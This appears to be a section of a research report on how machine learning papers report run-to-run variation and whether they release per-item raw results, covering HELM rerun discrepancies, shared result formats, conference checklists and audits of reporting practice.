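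The official run and the rerun each used 1,000 pairs of products, numbered the same way, but not one pair was the same. HELM uses a fixed seed to draw the pairs at random from a long table. A newer version of pandas, a data library, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different rows. A reader who matched the items by number would have compared answers to different questions.

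The largest discrepancy among the combinations that matched was on a benchmark of logical reasoning in plain English. Pythia-6.9B's official score was zero, and every official answer was blank. Batzner and colleagues found the cause by examining HELM's more detailed files. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so it cut the whole answer before scoring. The official run had used an online service, while the rerun used a local program, where the model gave non-empty answers and got a low but non-zero score. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the model could not do the task at all.

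On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed. The models had answered at temperature 1, so Batzner and colleagues attribute the disagreements mostly to random sampling. When most scores are zero, two runs can agree this often by chance. If each run succeeded independently on 4% of the items, the two would agree on 0.04² + 0.96² ≈ 92% of them. Some smaller differences on other benchmarks remain unexplained because the records lack enough detail about how the official runs worked.

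### What a usable release contains

Most of these analyses need only two tables, one with a row for each run and one with a row for each test item in each run. The following fields make these tables usable.

- A run identifier is a unique label that appears in both tables and links them. It also keeps two runs with identical settings apart.
- The seed, or one seed for each source of randomness, shows which runs had the same data split or starting weights. If two methods used the same splits, a reader can compare them split by split.
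- The configuration includes the hyperparameters, data, software versions and hardware and, for a language model, the temperature and the program that ran the test. Batzner and colleagues cite scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU. The difference came from the test programs.
- The model version should be exact. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, note that different sources may list one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". For an online model, the release should also give the provider and the date.
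- The item identifier should stay the same whatever order the items are in, and a hash of the content is a good safeguard. If several items share a passage or topic, another column should identify the group.
- The input as given is the complete prompt, including any instructions and worked examples, and not just the question from the benchmark.
- The output is the full response before any program extracts an answer from it. With the full response, a reader can score it again by other rules or notice that it is blank.
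- The score needs a definition. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was 5.47 for Llama-2-7B in one program and 8.79 in another, although the underlying predictions were equally good. One program averaged over tokens and the other over words.
- Failures and exclusions need rows of their own, with a reason. In the benchmark that included gemma:7b, another model failed to classify 5 of 4,501 articles, and the researchers dropped them. Madeyski and colleagues argue that such articles should count as kept, since in a real review they would go to a person.

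It is also useful to release data on time and cost. Batzner and colleagues compared Codex and OpenClaw, two agent programs that let a language model use tools. With the same model, both solved 45.1% of the tasks in a benchmark, but Codex cost about $0.70 per task and OpenClaw about $1.00.

For methods A and B from the earlier sections, a few rows of the per-run table might look like this.

| Run | Method | Seed | Data split | Settings | Code version | Status | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
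|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-01 | A | 1 | 1 | a.json | 1.2 | finished | 81 | 82 |
| A-02 | A | 2 | 1 | a.json | 1.2 | finished | 76 | 74 |
| B-01 | B | 1 | 1 | b.json | 1.2 | finished | 82 | 81 |
| B-02 | B | 2 | 1 | b.json | 1.2 | finished | 64 | 65 |
| B-03 | B | 3 | 1 | b.json | 1.2 | finished | 82 | 83 |

With all 20 rows of the full table, readers could recompute every statistic and redraw every plot of A and B. They could also confirm from the validation column that B's failed run was easy to spot before the final test. The split column shows that every run used the same division of the data, so the spread excludes variation from the choice of split, which Bouthillier and colleagues found to be the largest source. A crashed run would have a row with "crashed" as its status and no accuracy. If the test set had 1,000 items, the per-item table would have 20,000 rows, one for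 each item in each run.

### Two shared formats

Readers can combine results from different papers more easily if the per-run and per-item tables share a format. Every Eval Ever and OpenEval organise these tables differently.

| | Every Eval Ever | OpenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Main record | One evaluation run of one model | One test item, with all the models' responses to it |
| Per-item results | Optional, in a linked file | Always included |
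| Size in 2026 | 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks, over 200,000 average scores | 444 models, over 160,000 items, over 10.7 million responses |
| Sources | Papers, leaderboards and test programs | Existing repositories such as HELM, and new runs |

Every Eval Ever is better suited to tracing where a score came from. Each record includes who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and which program and settings they used. Its per-item file has fields for the prompt, the output, the score, the hash, the number of tokens, the response time and any error. Every run has its own identifier, so conflicting results for the same model can be kept together. Accepted records never change, and a correction is a new record that links to the old one.

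Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records so that it can include results from older papers. Many of these records give little beyond a model, a benchmark and a score, so readers cannot use them for paired comparisons. The format works best for text benchmarks and only partly covers images, human preference votes and groups of interacting models. Users also have to find duplicates themselves, which can be hard when the same model or benchmark appears under different names. Reuel and colleagues built a layer on top of the format to match such names.

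OpenEval is better suited to studying items, since all the responses to a question are in one place. Its format keeps the original question separate from the version that the model received, and each response can have several scores. However, the number of models per data set ranges from 11 to 252. With 11 models, an estimate of an item's discrimination is nearly useless, because chance would often produce a correlation of 0.3. The format also sets few rules for how contributors write questions and responses, so readers may need to write new code for each benchmark.

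Both formats are meant for recording tests of finished models. A study that trains a method ten times would have to enter its results as ten separate models or runs. Every Eval Ever has no main field for the training seed, though contributors can add one under additional details. A plain table like the one for A and B is simpler for such a study.

### Why code and model weights are not substitutes

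Released code is not always enough for readers to generate the raw results themselves. In Entity-Matching, the same code and seed selected entirely different test items after a software update. A seed may also fail to reproduce a training run on another computer. If a rerun gives a different average, readers cannot tell whether the cause is chance, a changed library or a mistake in the paper.

Reruns also cost money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their repository would cost about $220,000 at a mid-range model's prices and about $370,000 at an expensive model's. They assume short questions and answers, and exclude failed attempts and the much higher cost of testing agents. Retraining the models would add far more.

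With released weights, readers can test a model without retraining it, but each set of weights comes from a single run. If only the weights from the run of method B that scored 83 were released, readers could test that model as often as they liked and never learn that another run had scored 65. Readers also can't recover a language model's original outputs from its weights if it draws its answers at random. With Pythia, the weights alone would have been misleading, because the local rerun gave ordinary answers. Only the stored official outputs showed that the published zero came from blank text.

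Readers cannot tell from raw results how a method would do on new data or whether the training program contains a bug. They still need the code to check these things.

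## How many papers report variation, and what do conferences require?

The calculations in the earlier sections need at least a measure of spread and the number of runs. Several researchers have counted how often papers report variation, but each count covers one conference or research area and uses a different rule for what to include.

### Conference papers from 2017 to 2020

Bajgar and colleagues searched the text of the 194 papers from ICLR 2017, a leading conference on neural networks. Of these, 174 had a heading containing the word "experiment", so nearly all reported experiments. Only 11 papers contained a term related to hypothesis testing, such as "p-value", "t-test" or "Wilcoxon", and 11 contained "confidence interval". At most 22 papers, or 11%, therefore contained either kind of term.

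Bajgar and colleagues call this a rough survey. They did not search for "standard deviation", "error bar" or a plus-minus sign, so they missed papers that reported spread in the most common ways. They also counted any paper that mentioned a t-test, whether or not it ran one. Their check of individual papers is more reliable but much narrower. Four papers at the conference had results on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and none reported a test, an interval or an average over several runs.

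Bouthillier and Varoquaux surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 about how they had run their experiments. Studies typically reported four results per model and task to indicate the variance, and about half used a different random seed for each experiment. Only 35.6% of the NeurIPS authors and 48.6% of the ICLR authors replied, and careful experimenters may have been more likely to reply. Four runs are also too few to reveal occasional failures reliably.

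### Graph learning from 2017 to 2026

Graph learning deals with data in the form of networks, such as molecules or papers that cite one another. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from the tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers. A paper counted as reporting standard deviations if more than 30% of its results had one. The share of papers that did so rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has hardly changed since.

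The 30% threshold is lenient, because a paper can pass with no standard deviation on two thirds of its results. But it does accommodate tables that mix a paper's own runs with scores copied from older papers.

In ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, the program found only 63.9% of the results it should have extracted, but 99.2% of those it did extract were correct. The missing results would distort the trend only if they had standard deviations more or less often than the rest. All the papers in the study came from a public preprint archive, which holds about 80% of the papers from the three main machine learning conferences between 2022 and 2024. Ritzert found them by following citations to and from a few well-known papers, so obscure work is probably underrepresented.

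Missing standard deviations and run counts also hampered Ritzert's main analysis, a search for papers that reported a worse score for an older method than others had already published. If neither of two scores had a standard deviation, Ritzert treated any difference between them as significant. If a paper's number of runs was unavailable, Ritzert assumed four. Many papers mention this number only in an appendix, and their wording varies so much that the smaller language models could not reliably find it.

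### Two audits from 2026

Software defect prediction uses machine learning to guess which parts of a program contain bugs. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 101 of an estimated 1,585 papers published between 2019 and 2023, and two people read each one.

In 83 of the papers, the authors repeated the experiment or tested on several splits of the data, so they could have reported how much their results varied. Only 32 of the 83 (39%) did, for example with a standard deviation or a box plot. The Wilson interval for this share across the whole field is about 29% to 49%. The sample was random and covered 74 journals and conferences, so it reflects ordinary practice in the field better than a study of one leading conference would.

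Destefanis and colleagues found that 46 of the 101 papers used significance tests, and that 28 of those corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because a typical paper ran 24 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 71%.

In the other audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored twelve papers that introduced language model benchmarks, eight for agents and four of older kinds. They did not count error bars. The closest of their five categories was inference settings, which includes the seed, the number of attempts per task and how the attempts are combined. Only the WebArena and AgentBench papers got full marks in this category.

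One person did all the scoring, and some of the decisions are debatable. For example, AgentBench got full marks and SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, got half, although both papers named the sampling method, made one attempt per task, and didn't name the software that ran the open models. Twelve famous papers also can't show how common a practice is. But the details are informative, because a paper that makes one attempt per task has no variation between runs to report.

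### Why the shares differ

Some of the difference between fields comes from how papers were counted. A search for "confidence interval" finds fewer papers than a search for standard deviations in tables. Destefanis and colleagues also left out papers with only one result per method.

The time and money a run takes also matter. Many graph learning experiments train small networks on small data sets, so a researcher can repeat them ten times in an afternoon. By contrast, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that running an agent once on every task in a benchmark like SWE-bench (2,294 tasks) or WebArena (812 tasks) costs thousands of dollars per model. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine learning research, cites the price of repeated training as its reason for omitting significance tests.

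The extra work of reporting variation does not explain the figures for defect prediction, because the 83 papers already had several results for each method and calculating the spread would have taken almost no effort. It also does not explain why *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reported only the mean after running every experiment ten times.

Papers may leave out standard deviations partly to save space. A typical defect prediction study tests five methods on ten data sets with three measures, which gives 150 results, and adding a standard deviation for each would double how many numbers the tables contain. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that researchers may also prefer to use their computing time for tuning, since reviewers like high scores and do not seem to insist on sound statistics. A reviewer is more likely to notice missing standard deviations in a field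 where four papers in five print them.

### What NeurIPS asks

NeurIPS first required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020), a report on that year's programme, remarked that machine learning researchers seldom carried out statistical analysis. In 2021 the conference's program chairs introduced a broader checklist that also covers ethics and effects on society. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin et al., 2021) says the chairs wanted to place little burden on authors.

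In 2021, NeurIPS asked authors a short question about whether they had reported error bars, for example across repeated runs with different seeds. Its 2022 guidelines explained that confidence intervals and significance tests for the main experiments also counted as a "yes". NeurIPS expanded the question in 2023 to include other information about statistical significance, and added a long list of instructions in 2024.

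NeurIPS currently asks whether a paper reports error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. In its 2026 guidelines, it asks authors to do the following:

- State which source of variation the error bars cover, such as the data split or the starting weights.
- Explain the calculation, for example a formula, a library function or the bootstrap.
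- Give the assumptions, such as normally distributed errors.
- Make clear whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.
- Label bars that extend only one sigma (one standard deviation or standard error) either side of the mean. Authors who have not checked that the errors are normal should preferably show two sigma and not call it a 96% confidence interval.
- Avoid symmetric bars that reach impossible values, such as a negative error rate, when results are lopsided.

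The NeurIPS item does not mention the number of runs. The *Reproducibility Checklist* that NAACL, a language processing conference, used in 2021 included an item for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The NeurIPS item also does not cover individual scores, so a paper that reported "80 ± 5.35" for both A and B, with the right labels, would satisfy it.

NeurIPS requires authors to complete the checklist, but not to report error bars. It rejects papers without a checklist before review, but accepts a "no" answer with a proper justification, such as computational expense. Under its 2026 reviewing guidelines for papers on evaluations and data sets, a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. Publishing the answers with the paper was optional in 2021 but is now required.

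Other conferences have similar checklists. According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), the main language processing conferences introduced one in 2020, and AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, required its own in 2021. Three computer vision conferences and IJCAI, another general conference, provided a checklist but did not collect the answers.

### How authors answer

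Some papers report everything that NeurIPS asks for. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark* (2026), a study of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, reports means and standard deviations. It explains that the variation comes from five divisions of the data when the test data is similar to the training data, and from five seeds on a fixed division when the test data is unfamiliar.

Papers answer "no" in different circumstances. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "no" although its experiments used three seeds, and it reports the average and best results without error bars. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives three reasons for its "no": its values are already averages over at least ten seeds, only the general pattern matters for its conclusions, and five repetitions would mean training more than 13,000 models. These two cases don't show how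 common each answer is, but a count of "yes" and "no" answers would group papers like these, which ran several seeds without reporting the spread, with papers that could run their experiments only once.

### Recht's criticism and the replies

The computer scientist Ben Recht criticized the checklist in a 2025 blog post. By Recht's count, it had grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, with three times as many items. Recht had little against the 2021 question, since it is good to know whether a method's results are stable or vary wildly, but objected to the later instructions. Recht asked why anyone else should care whether someone who runs a program ten times handled the normal approximation properly.

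Recht sees statistics as arbitrary rules for granting approval. These rules make sense for new medicines, Recht argues, but nobody has explained whether they improve the roughly 30,000 papers submitted to NeurIPS. Recht adds that the field's major advances, such as attention (the core mechanism of transformers), came from researchers' intuition and not from careful statistics. On a benchmark like AIME, with 15 problems, Recht thinks readers should just look at the answers, because it is interesting if a machine can solve even one problem.

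Recht also finds it telling that NeurIPS asks for details about error bars but does not require code, and blames this on the influence of the companies that submit papers. In a later post, *metascience of pull requests*, the only mandate Recht (2025) supports is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

The point about history is fair, but it concerns how researchers find new methods. Readers choosing between two published methods may have only a half-point difference to go on. Looking at the answers works for 15 problems if the researchers release those answers. It works less well for deciding whether a model that solved 12 is better than one that solved 11, especially if both would give different answers if run again. Bowyer and colleagues also distrust normal approximations on small benchmarks, but they recommend better intervals rather than none.

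*Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a reply on a statistics blog, agrees with Recht that more statistics can make work look more rigorous than it is, and does not present significance tests as the answer. But it objects that Recht's first post offers no other way of matching claims to evidence, and adds that readers often cannot tell what a paper's error bars represent. A later post on the same blog, *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes on the role* (2025), accepts that checklists can be useful but calls this one "ridiculously detailed".

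An interval can change how a result is interpreted. Earlier researchers had reported that language models were much better at finding the file that needs fixing on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, than on other programming tasks. This might mean that the models had memorised the benchmark, but the report gave no interval. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared 100 of the benchmark's tasks with similar tasks from the same software projects. GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its first three guesses in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap ran from −3 to +23, so they called the result inconclusive. Without the interval, the gap would have looked like confirmation of the earlier finding. Their result does not refute that finding, because the two studies used different tasks and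 measures.

NeurIPS has good reason to ask authors whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and what varied between runs. The answer takes one sentence and can change the conclusion, as it did in the few-shot experiments by Lafargue and colleagues. The NeurIPS advice about normality is harder to follow, because authors with three or five runs cannot reliably check for it.

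### Did checklists change what papers report?

The best evidence comes from natural language processing. Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 responses to a reproducibility checklist from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and compared them with a manual check of papers from before the checklist. Authors reported summary statistics more often after the checklist was introduced, but the improvement may then have stalled.

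The comparison has two weaknesses. First, researchers checked the earlier papers themselves, while the later figures rely on authors' answers about their own work, which can be too favourable. At NeurIPS 2019, about 40% of authors said they had provided code at submission. Pineau and colleagues found that reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Second, the checklist item gives "mean, variance, error bars" as examples of summary statistics, so authors who reported only a mean could truthfully answer "yes".

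Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Reporting more may not be the cause, since careful authors may also write better papers. Papers that answered "yes" to every item were accepted less often than expected from this trend, perhaps because some authors answered without checking.

The evidence that NeurIPS's requirements changed reporting is mostly that the two coincided. Standard deviations became common in graph learning between 2017 and 2022, while conferences were introducing their checklists. But the papers Ritzert surveyed came from many conferences, and other things changed in the same years. Reimers and Gurevych, among others, published their warnings about single scores, and OGB, a new collection of graph benchmarks with its own leaderboard, appeared in 2020. The share of papers with standard deviations then stayed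 at about 80% after NeurIPS expanded its instructions. This does not show that the instructions failed, because they mainly cover how to explain error bars, and Ritzert counted only whether papers reported standard deviations.

Experience in medicine makes it plausible that checklists improve reporting. Pineau and colleagues cite a review which found that CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials, led to more complete reporting on 22 items. Recht is still right that the NeurIPS experiment has no control group, but the conference could add one. NeurIPS announces randomised experiments on the review process in its 2026 handbook. The organisers could give half the authors the one-line question from 2021 and the other half the current instructions, then have independent readers count how many papers in each group report and explain the variation in their results.

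## How many papers publish their raw results?

A paper can label its error bars correctly without publishing the individual results behind them. The most quoted estimate of how many papers publish those results comes from Burnell and colleagues, who wrote in *Science* in 2023 that only 4% of papers in top AI venues "fully report" their evaluation results. They took the figure from an older survey of papers published between 2013 and 2016, which addressed a looser question.

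### Where the 4% comes from

In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) examined whether researchers document AI experiments well enough for others to repeat them. They surveyed 100 papers each from IJCAI 2013, AAAI 2014, IJCAI 2016 and AAAI 2016. Of these 400 papers, 325 described experiments and the rest were theoretical.

For each of the 325 papers, they answered a list of yes-or-no questions about the method, the data and the experiment. One question was "Are the results shared?", where "results" meant the experiment's actual output, such as the class that a program assigned to each example. For the blood-cell network, that would be the label it gave each test image. A table of accuracies very likely did not count, because almost every paper with an experiment has one.

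Of the 325 papers, 12 (3.7%) published their raw results, according to *Research method in AI* (Kjensmo, 2017), the master's thesis that first described the survey. The 2018 paper gives this figure only as a bar in a chart, with the remark that few papers provide their results.

| Conference | Papers with experiments | Papers sharing results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2013 | 71 | 0 | 0% |
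| AAAI 2014 | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |
| AAAI 2016 | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |
| IJCAI 2016 | 84 | 8 | 9.5% |

Eight of the 12 papers came from IJCAI 2016, although IJCAI accepted no supplementary files and discouraged even anonymous links to them. Kjensmo did not consider the differences between the conferences reliable.

Kjensmo designed the survey to be quick, estimating 10 to 12 minutes per paper, and did not contact the authors. If a paper referred to supplementary material, the procedure was to open that material and record whether it included results data. The procedure did not include checking whether the data were complete, so a paper could get a "yes" for releasing the output of one method on one data set. "Fully report" therefore overstates what the survey measured, and the share of papers with complete results may have been below 3.7%.

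### What the figure can support now

The survey is good evidence that papers at these two conferences rarely shared results in those years. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 325 is 2.1% to 6.3%. Gundersen and Kjensmo give a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points, but that margin is for a share of 50%. Applied to the observed share of 3.7%, it would give a range that extends below zero.

The sample was random except for IJCAI 2013, where more than half of the papers came from an earlier survey of a single conference track, on software agents. Leaving out that conference raises the share only to 4.7% (12 of 254), so the uneven sampling makes little difference.

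The figure is much less informative about papers published today. The newest papers in the survey are ten years old, and none came from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. Sharing code has also become more common. Only 8% of the surveyed papers shared the code for their method. In a later article for AAAI's online magazine, Gundersen reports that about 75% of submissions came with code after NeurIPS and ICML introduced a reproducibility checklist. The two percentages come from different conferences, so they don't measure a trend exactly, but the gap is large. Kjensmo noticed that authors who shared results had sometimes bundled them with their code, so the proportion of papers with results may have risen too.

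The supplement is now an obvious place for authors at the main conferences to put their raw results. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, collected 3,414 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 1,547 of them (45%) had a supplement. This figure doesn't measure how many papers released their results, because a supplement may contain only proofs or code, and some authors put their results on other websites instead.

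### Partial and complete releases in root cause analysis

More recent counts cover fewer papers but use more exact criteria. Hu and colleagues found that one root cause analysis method can lead another overall but trail it on individual applications. They also checked what 23 papers in that field, published between 2021 and 2026, had released.

A release counted as containing per-case outputs if at least one file gave a method's ranking or prediction for an identifiable fault. It counted as complete if such files existed for every method on every data set in the paper's main comparison.

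| What the release contained | Papers |
|---|---|
| Outputs of every method, but only for a simulation study | 1 |
| Outputs of the authors' own method on their test cases | 3 |
| Outputs for a single demonstration case | 3 |
| No per-case outputs | 14 |
| Release expired or unreachable | 2 |

Seven papers therefore passed the first test, and none of the 21 that Hu and colleagues could check passed the second. A reader could not recompute all the paired comparisons in the main results of any of these papers without rerunning the methods.

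The seven partial releases differ greatly in usefulness. Three are single demonstration cases left in tutorial notebooks, which store the output of the last run, and a single case isn't enough to compare methods. Three other papers released the outputs of their own method, but not those of the older methods they tested. A researcher with a new method can run it on the same faults and compare it with the paper's method case by case. The remaining paper, on CIRCA, released the rankings of every method in its simulation study but not those for its data from a real production system.

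At least four of these papers (19% of the 21) would probably have counted as a "yes" under the 2018 survey's looser question, or all seven (33%) if a single case was enough. The zero from the stricter test is therefore not evidence that sharing has declined since 2016.

All 17 papers that tested methods on more than one system reported a score for each system. Readers can see on which systems a method lost its lead, but they can't calculate how uncertain the difference between methods is.

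### Claims about compressed language models

The second strict count concerns language models that developers have compressed to save memory, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Developers often claim that the smaller model is practically as good as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked whether readers could verify such claims.

Singh set the search rules in advance and found 17 claims: seven in papers on compression methods, seven in official model descriptions or blog posts, and three in documents from software vendors. Singh excluded one because the sentence recorded for it did not appear in the source. For each of the other 16, Singh looked for results on individual test items from the same tasks as the claim.

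None of the 16 sources had released raw results for the relevant tasks. Three had released results for individual items on other tasks, and the other 13 had released none. Four of the 16 also left out basic summary information, such as the number of test items or the original model's score, or showed their main evidence only in a chart that readers couldn't extract numbers from.

Requiring the tasks to match is strict but reasonable. If a developer claims that compression did not affect a model's mathematics, readers can't check the claim with a file of the model's answers to history questions. The claims may still be true, and Singh thinks several of them probably are.

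More than half of the original 17 claims came from companies' web pages and documentation rather than papers. A company that publishes a model description has no reviewers to ask for more evidence, so the result for research papers alone might be different. The audit's sample of seven papers is too small to tell.

### Traces and failed runs

The most favourable recent figure comes from research on language model pipelines, which work in several steps, such as searching for documents, passing them to a model and then using a tool. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, audited 55 papers on such systems from 2022 to 2025. They found that 61% of the papers lacked intermediate execution traces, which record what happened between the input and the final answer, so about 39% provided traces of some kind.

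That is about ten times the share in the 2018 survey, but the two figures measure different things. A trace shows how a system reached an answer, which can be more informative than a list of right and wrong answers, but it doesn't by itself provide the score on every test item or the outputs of competing systems. Pattnayak and Bhatia also found that 75% of the papers lacked randomness controls, such as seeds, so readers who have a trace may still be unable to repeat the run that produced it.

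*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI systems and found that none reported how many runs had failed. Without that number, a team could release the results of 95 successful runs and readers wouldn't know that another five had crashed.

### How far these counts generalise

The definitions explain much of the difference between the figures.

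| Audit | What it covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and Kjensmo | 325 conference papers with experiments, 2013–2016 | Any results data in material the paper referred to | 12 (3.7%) |
| Hu and colleagues, first test | 21 papers on root cause analysis, 2021–2026 | A ranking or prediction for at least one identifiable case | 7 (33%) |
| Hu and colleagues, second test | The same 21 papers | Outputs for every method and data set in the main comparison | 0 |
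| Singh | 16 claims about compressed language models | Per-item results for the tasks behind the claim | 0 |
| Pattnayak and Bhatia | 55 papers on language model pipelines, 2022–2025 | Intermediate execution traces | About 39% |
| Masters and colleagues | 50 code repositories | The number of failed runs | 0 |

Either 33% or none of the 21 papers on root cause analysis count as publishing their raw results, depending on the definition used, so a writer who quotes either figure should also give its definition.

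The two strict audits show that releasing complete outputs is not normal practice in their fields. If half of all root cause analysis papers released them, a random sample of 21 would include no such paper about once in two million tries. But the audits cannot show whether the practice is rare or just uncommon, because if 10% of papers released complete outputs, a random sample of 21 would still include none of them 11% of the time.

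Neither sample was random. Hu and colleagues started from the benchmark papers in their field, then added the methods those papers compared and later papers that cited them, as long as they could get the full text. This probably favours well-known work, whose authors may be more or less likely to share than others. Singh included every claim that met the search rules, but the rules covered only claims made in words, so they missed developers who printed two similar scores side by side without comment. Singh warns against treating the result as an estimate for the whole field.

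The audits may also have missed some releases. Hu and colleagues followed the links in each paper, so they would not have found outputs that the authors posted elsewhere or sent on request. One of them did the checking, on two days in October 2026, and authors can add or remove files at any time. Singh also worked without a second human reader, but used two separate language model sessions to extract information from the sources and then resolved the disagreements between them.

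Extending these results to other fields is risky because fields differ widely in how often their papers report variation, and they may differ as much in how often they release raw results. The 2018 survey covered a wider range of topics but is too old to show current practice. Together, the counts support the claim that few papers release complete results, but not a current percentage, such as 4%, for machine learning as a whole.

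The audits cited here also did not record how many papers listed the score of every run.

### Details missing from public records

Every Eval Ever, the shared repository of evaluation results, provides indirect evidence. Batzner and colleagues examined its records from 31 test programs and reporting formats. For each source, they calculated the share of records in which a given field was filled in, then averaged the 31 shares.

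| Detail | Average share of records |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the answer | 23% |

The records nearly always identify the model and the benchmark, but they usually lack the information needed to interpret or repeat the test.

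These averages give a small format with careful records the same weight as a huge one with poor records. For example, the average share of records that include the name of the service that ran the model is 27%, but only 2% of all records include it, because the largest collections usually leave it out.

The Evaluation Cards website, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, shows similar gaps. Reuel and colleagues built the project on the same format. The website lists 78% of results as missing at least one detail of the test set-up. The most common gaps are output length, missing for 77%, and decoding settings such as temperature, missing for 76%. The two projects are closely connected, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

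A blank field is also weak evidence about whether a team published its raw results. A team might publish every answer its model gave but forget to state the temperature, or describe all its settings but publish only an average. Batzner and colleagues add that their collection favours sources whose data were easy to obtain. Still, the completion rates show that many public scores lack even a few words of description, which take far less effort to provide than a file of outputs.

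### Where raw results are available

Some organisations do publish results in bulk. Burnell and colleagues singled out HELM because its developers had released results on individual test items for a variety of models across the whole benchmark. Batzner and colleagues later used those files to trace a published score of zero to blank answers.

The archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, is another large source. It includes per-item results for both original models and compressed versions made by volunteers. Neural Magic and Red Hat have published similar files for their compressed versions of Llama 3.1, including the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Without running any models, Singh used these two sources to assemble 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task.

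In 145 of these comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions from one subject, compression changed 34 answers from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

Public files are not always usable. Singh listed 2,055 possible comparisons but had to leave out 248, most often because there was no results file for the task. In some others, the original and the compressed model had answered entirely different questions, so the difference between their published scores was not a paired comparison. Singh's software also could not read many valid files at first, and fixing this and a related error increased the number of usable comparisons by 44%. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the position paper behind OpenEval, surveys existing repositories and notes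 that some release item-level details only in unstructured or partly structured form.

Some individual research teams have also released their raw results. Hu and colleagues published a table of 19,893 rows that gives each method's output on each case and the settings of the run that produced it. They say that a program included with the table regenerates every number and figure in their paper within a few minutes. Singh also released the per-item outputs of the study's own experiments.

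Large amounts of raw data can therefore be public even though few papers release their own. A handful of repositories hold results for hundreds of well-known models on popular benchmarks, and these results make up most of the responses in OpenEval. Someone comparing two of those models has a good chance of finding the results for both. The chances are much worse for a new method that appears in only one paper, because often only its authors have run it.

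## Why are raw results rarely released, and what could change that?

Computing an average accuracy requires the result on every test item, so any team that reports one has had the raw results at some point. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, teams routinely discard these results after computing the average.

### What holds authors back

Burnell and colleagues suggest several reasons why raw results are rarely released. Conferences set strict page limits and short deadlines. Leaderboards and prizes reward the highest score, and most papers are mainly about a new algorithm, so the experiments get less attention. Researchers have little to gain from the extra work of cleaning, documenting and maintaining result files. Many also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up before they do.

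These explanations are plausible, but Burnell and colleagues did not measure how many authors each one affects. Other studies provide only indirect evidence.

Page limits may explain why a table has no standard deviations, but not why raw results are rarely released, since those would go in a supplement or an online archive. Deadlines are a better explanation, although authors could still upload the files after a conference accepts the paper.

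Authors' fear of exposing flaws has some basis, because critics can check only what authors release. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language model to check 100 randomly chosen papers against their code. The audit flagged 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, with a median of seven per paper. It couldn't check the other 13 because they had no code to compare. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial. Authors who release more can therefore expect more criticism, most of it justified, but the audit doesn't show whether this deters them from releasing more.

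As for scooping, other people do write papers using released results. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed error counts published by a benchmark's creators, and Mandujano Reyes reanalysed predictions released by the MMLU-Pro team. Neither case is evidence that the reanalysis kept the original team from publishing a paper.

There is little evidence on whether researchers get credit for releasing raw results. In natural language processing, papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were accepted more often, but this suggests at most that reviewers do not punish openness, and the checklist did not ask for raw results.

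### Test questions in training data

If test questions and their answers are online, developers may include them in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Researchers call this contamination. Releasing raw results could make it worse, because the files may contain the questions, the correct answers and many models' attempted solutions.

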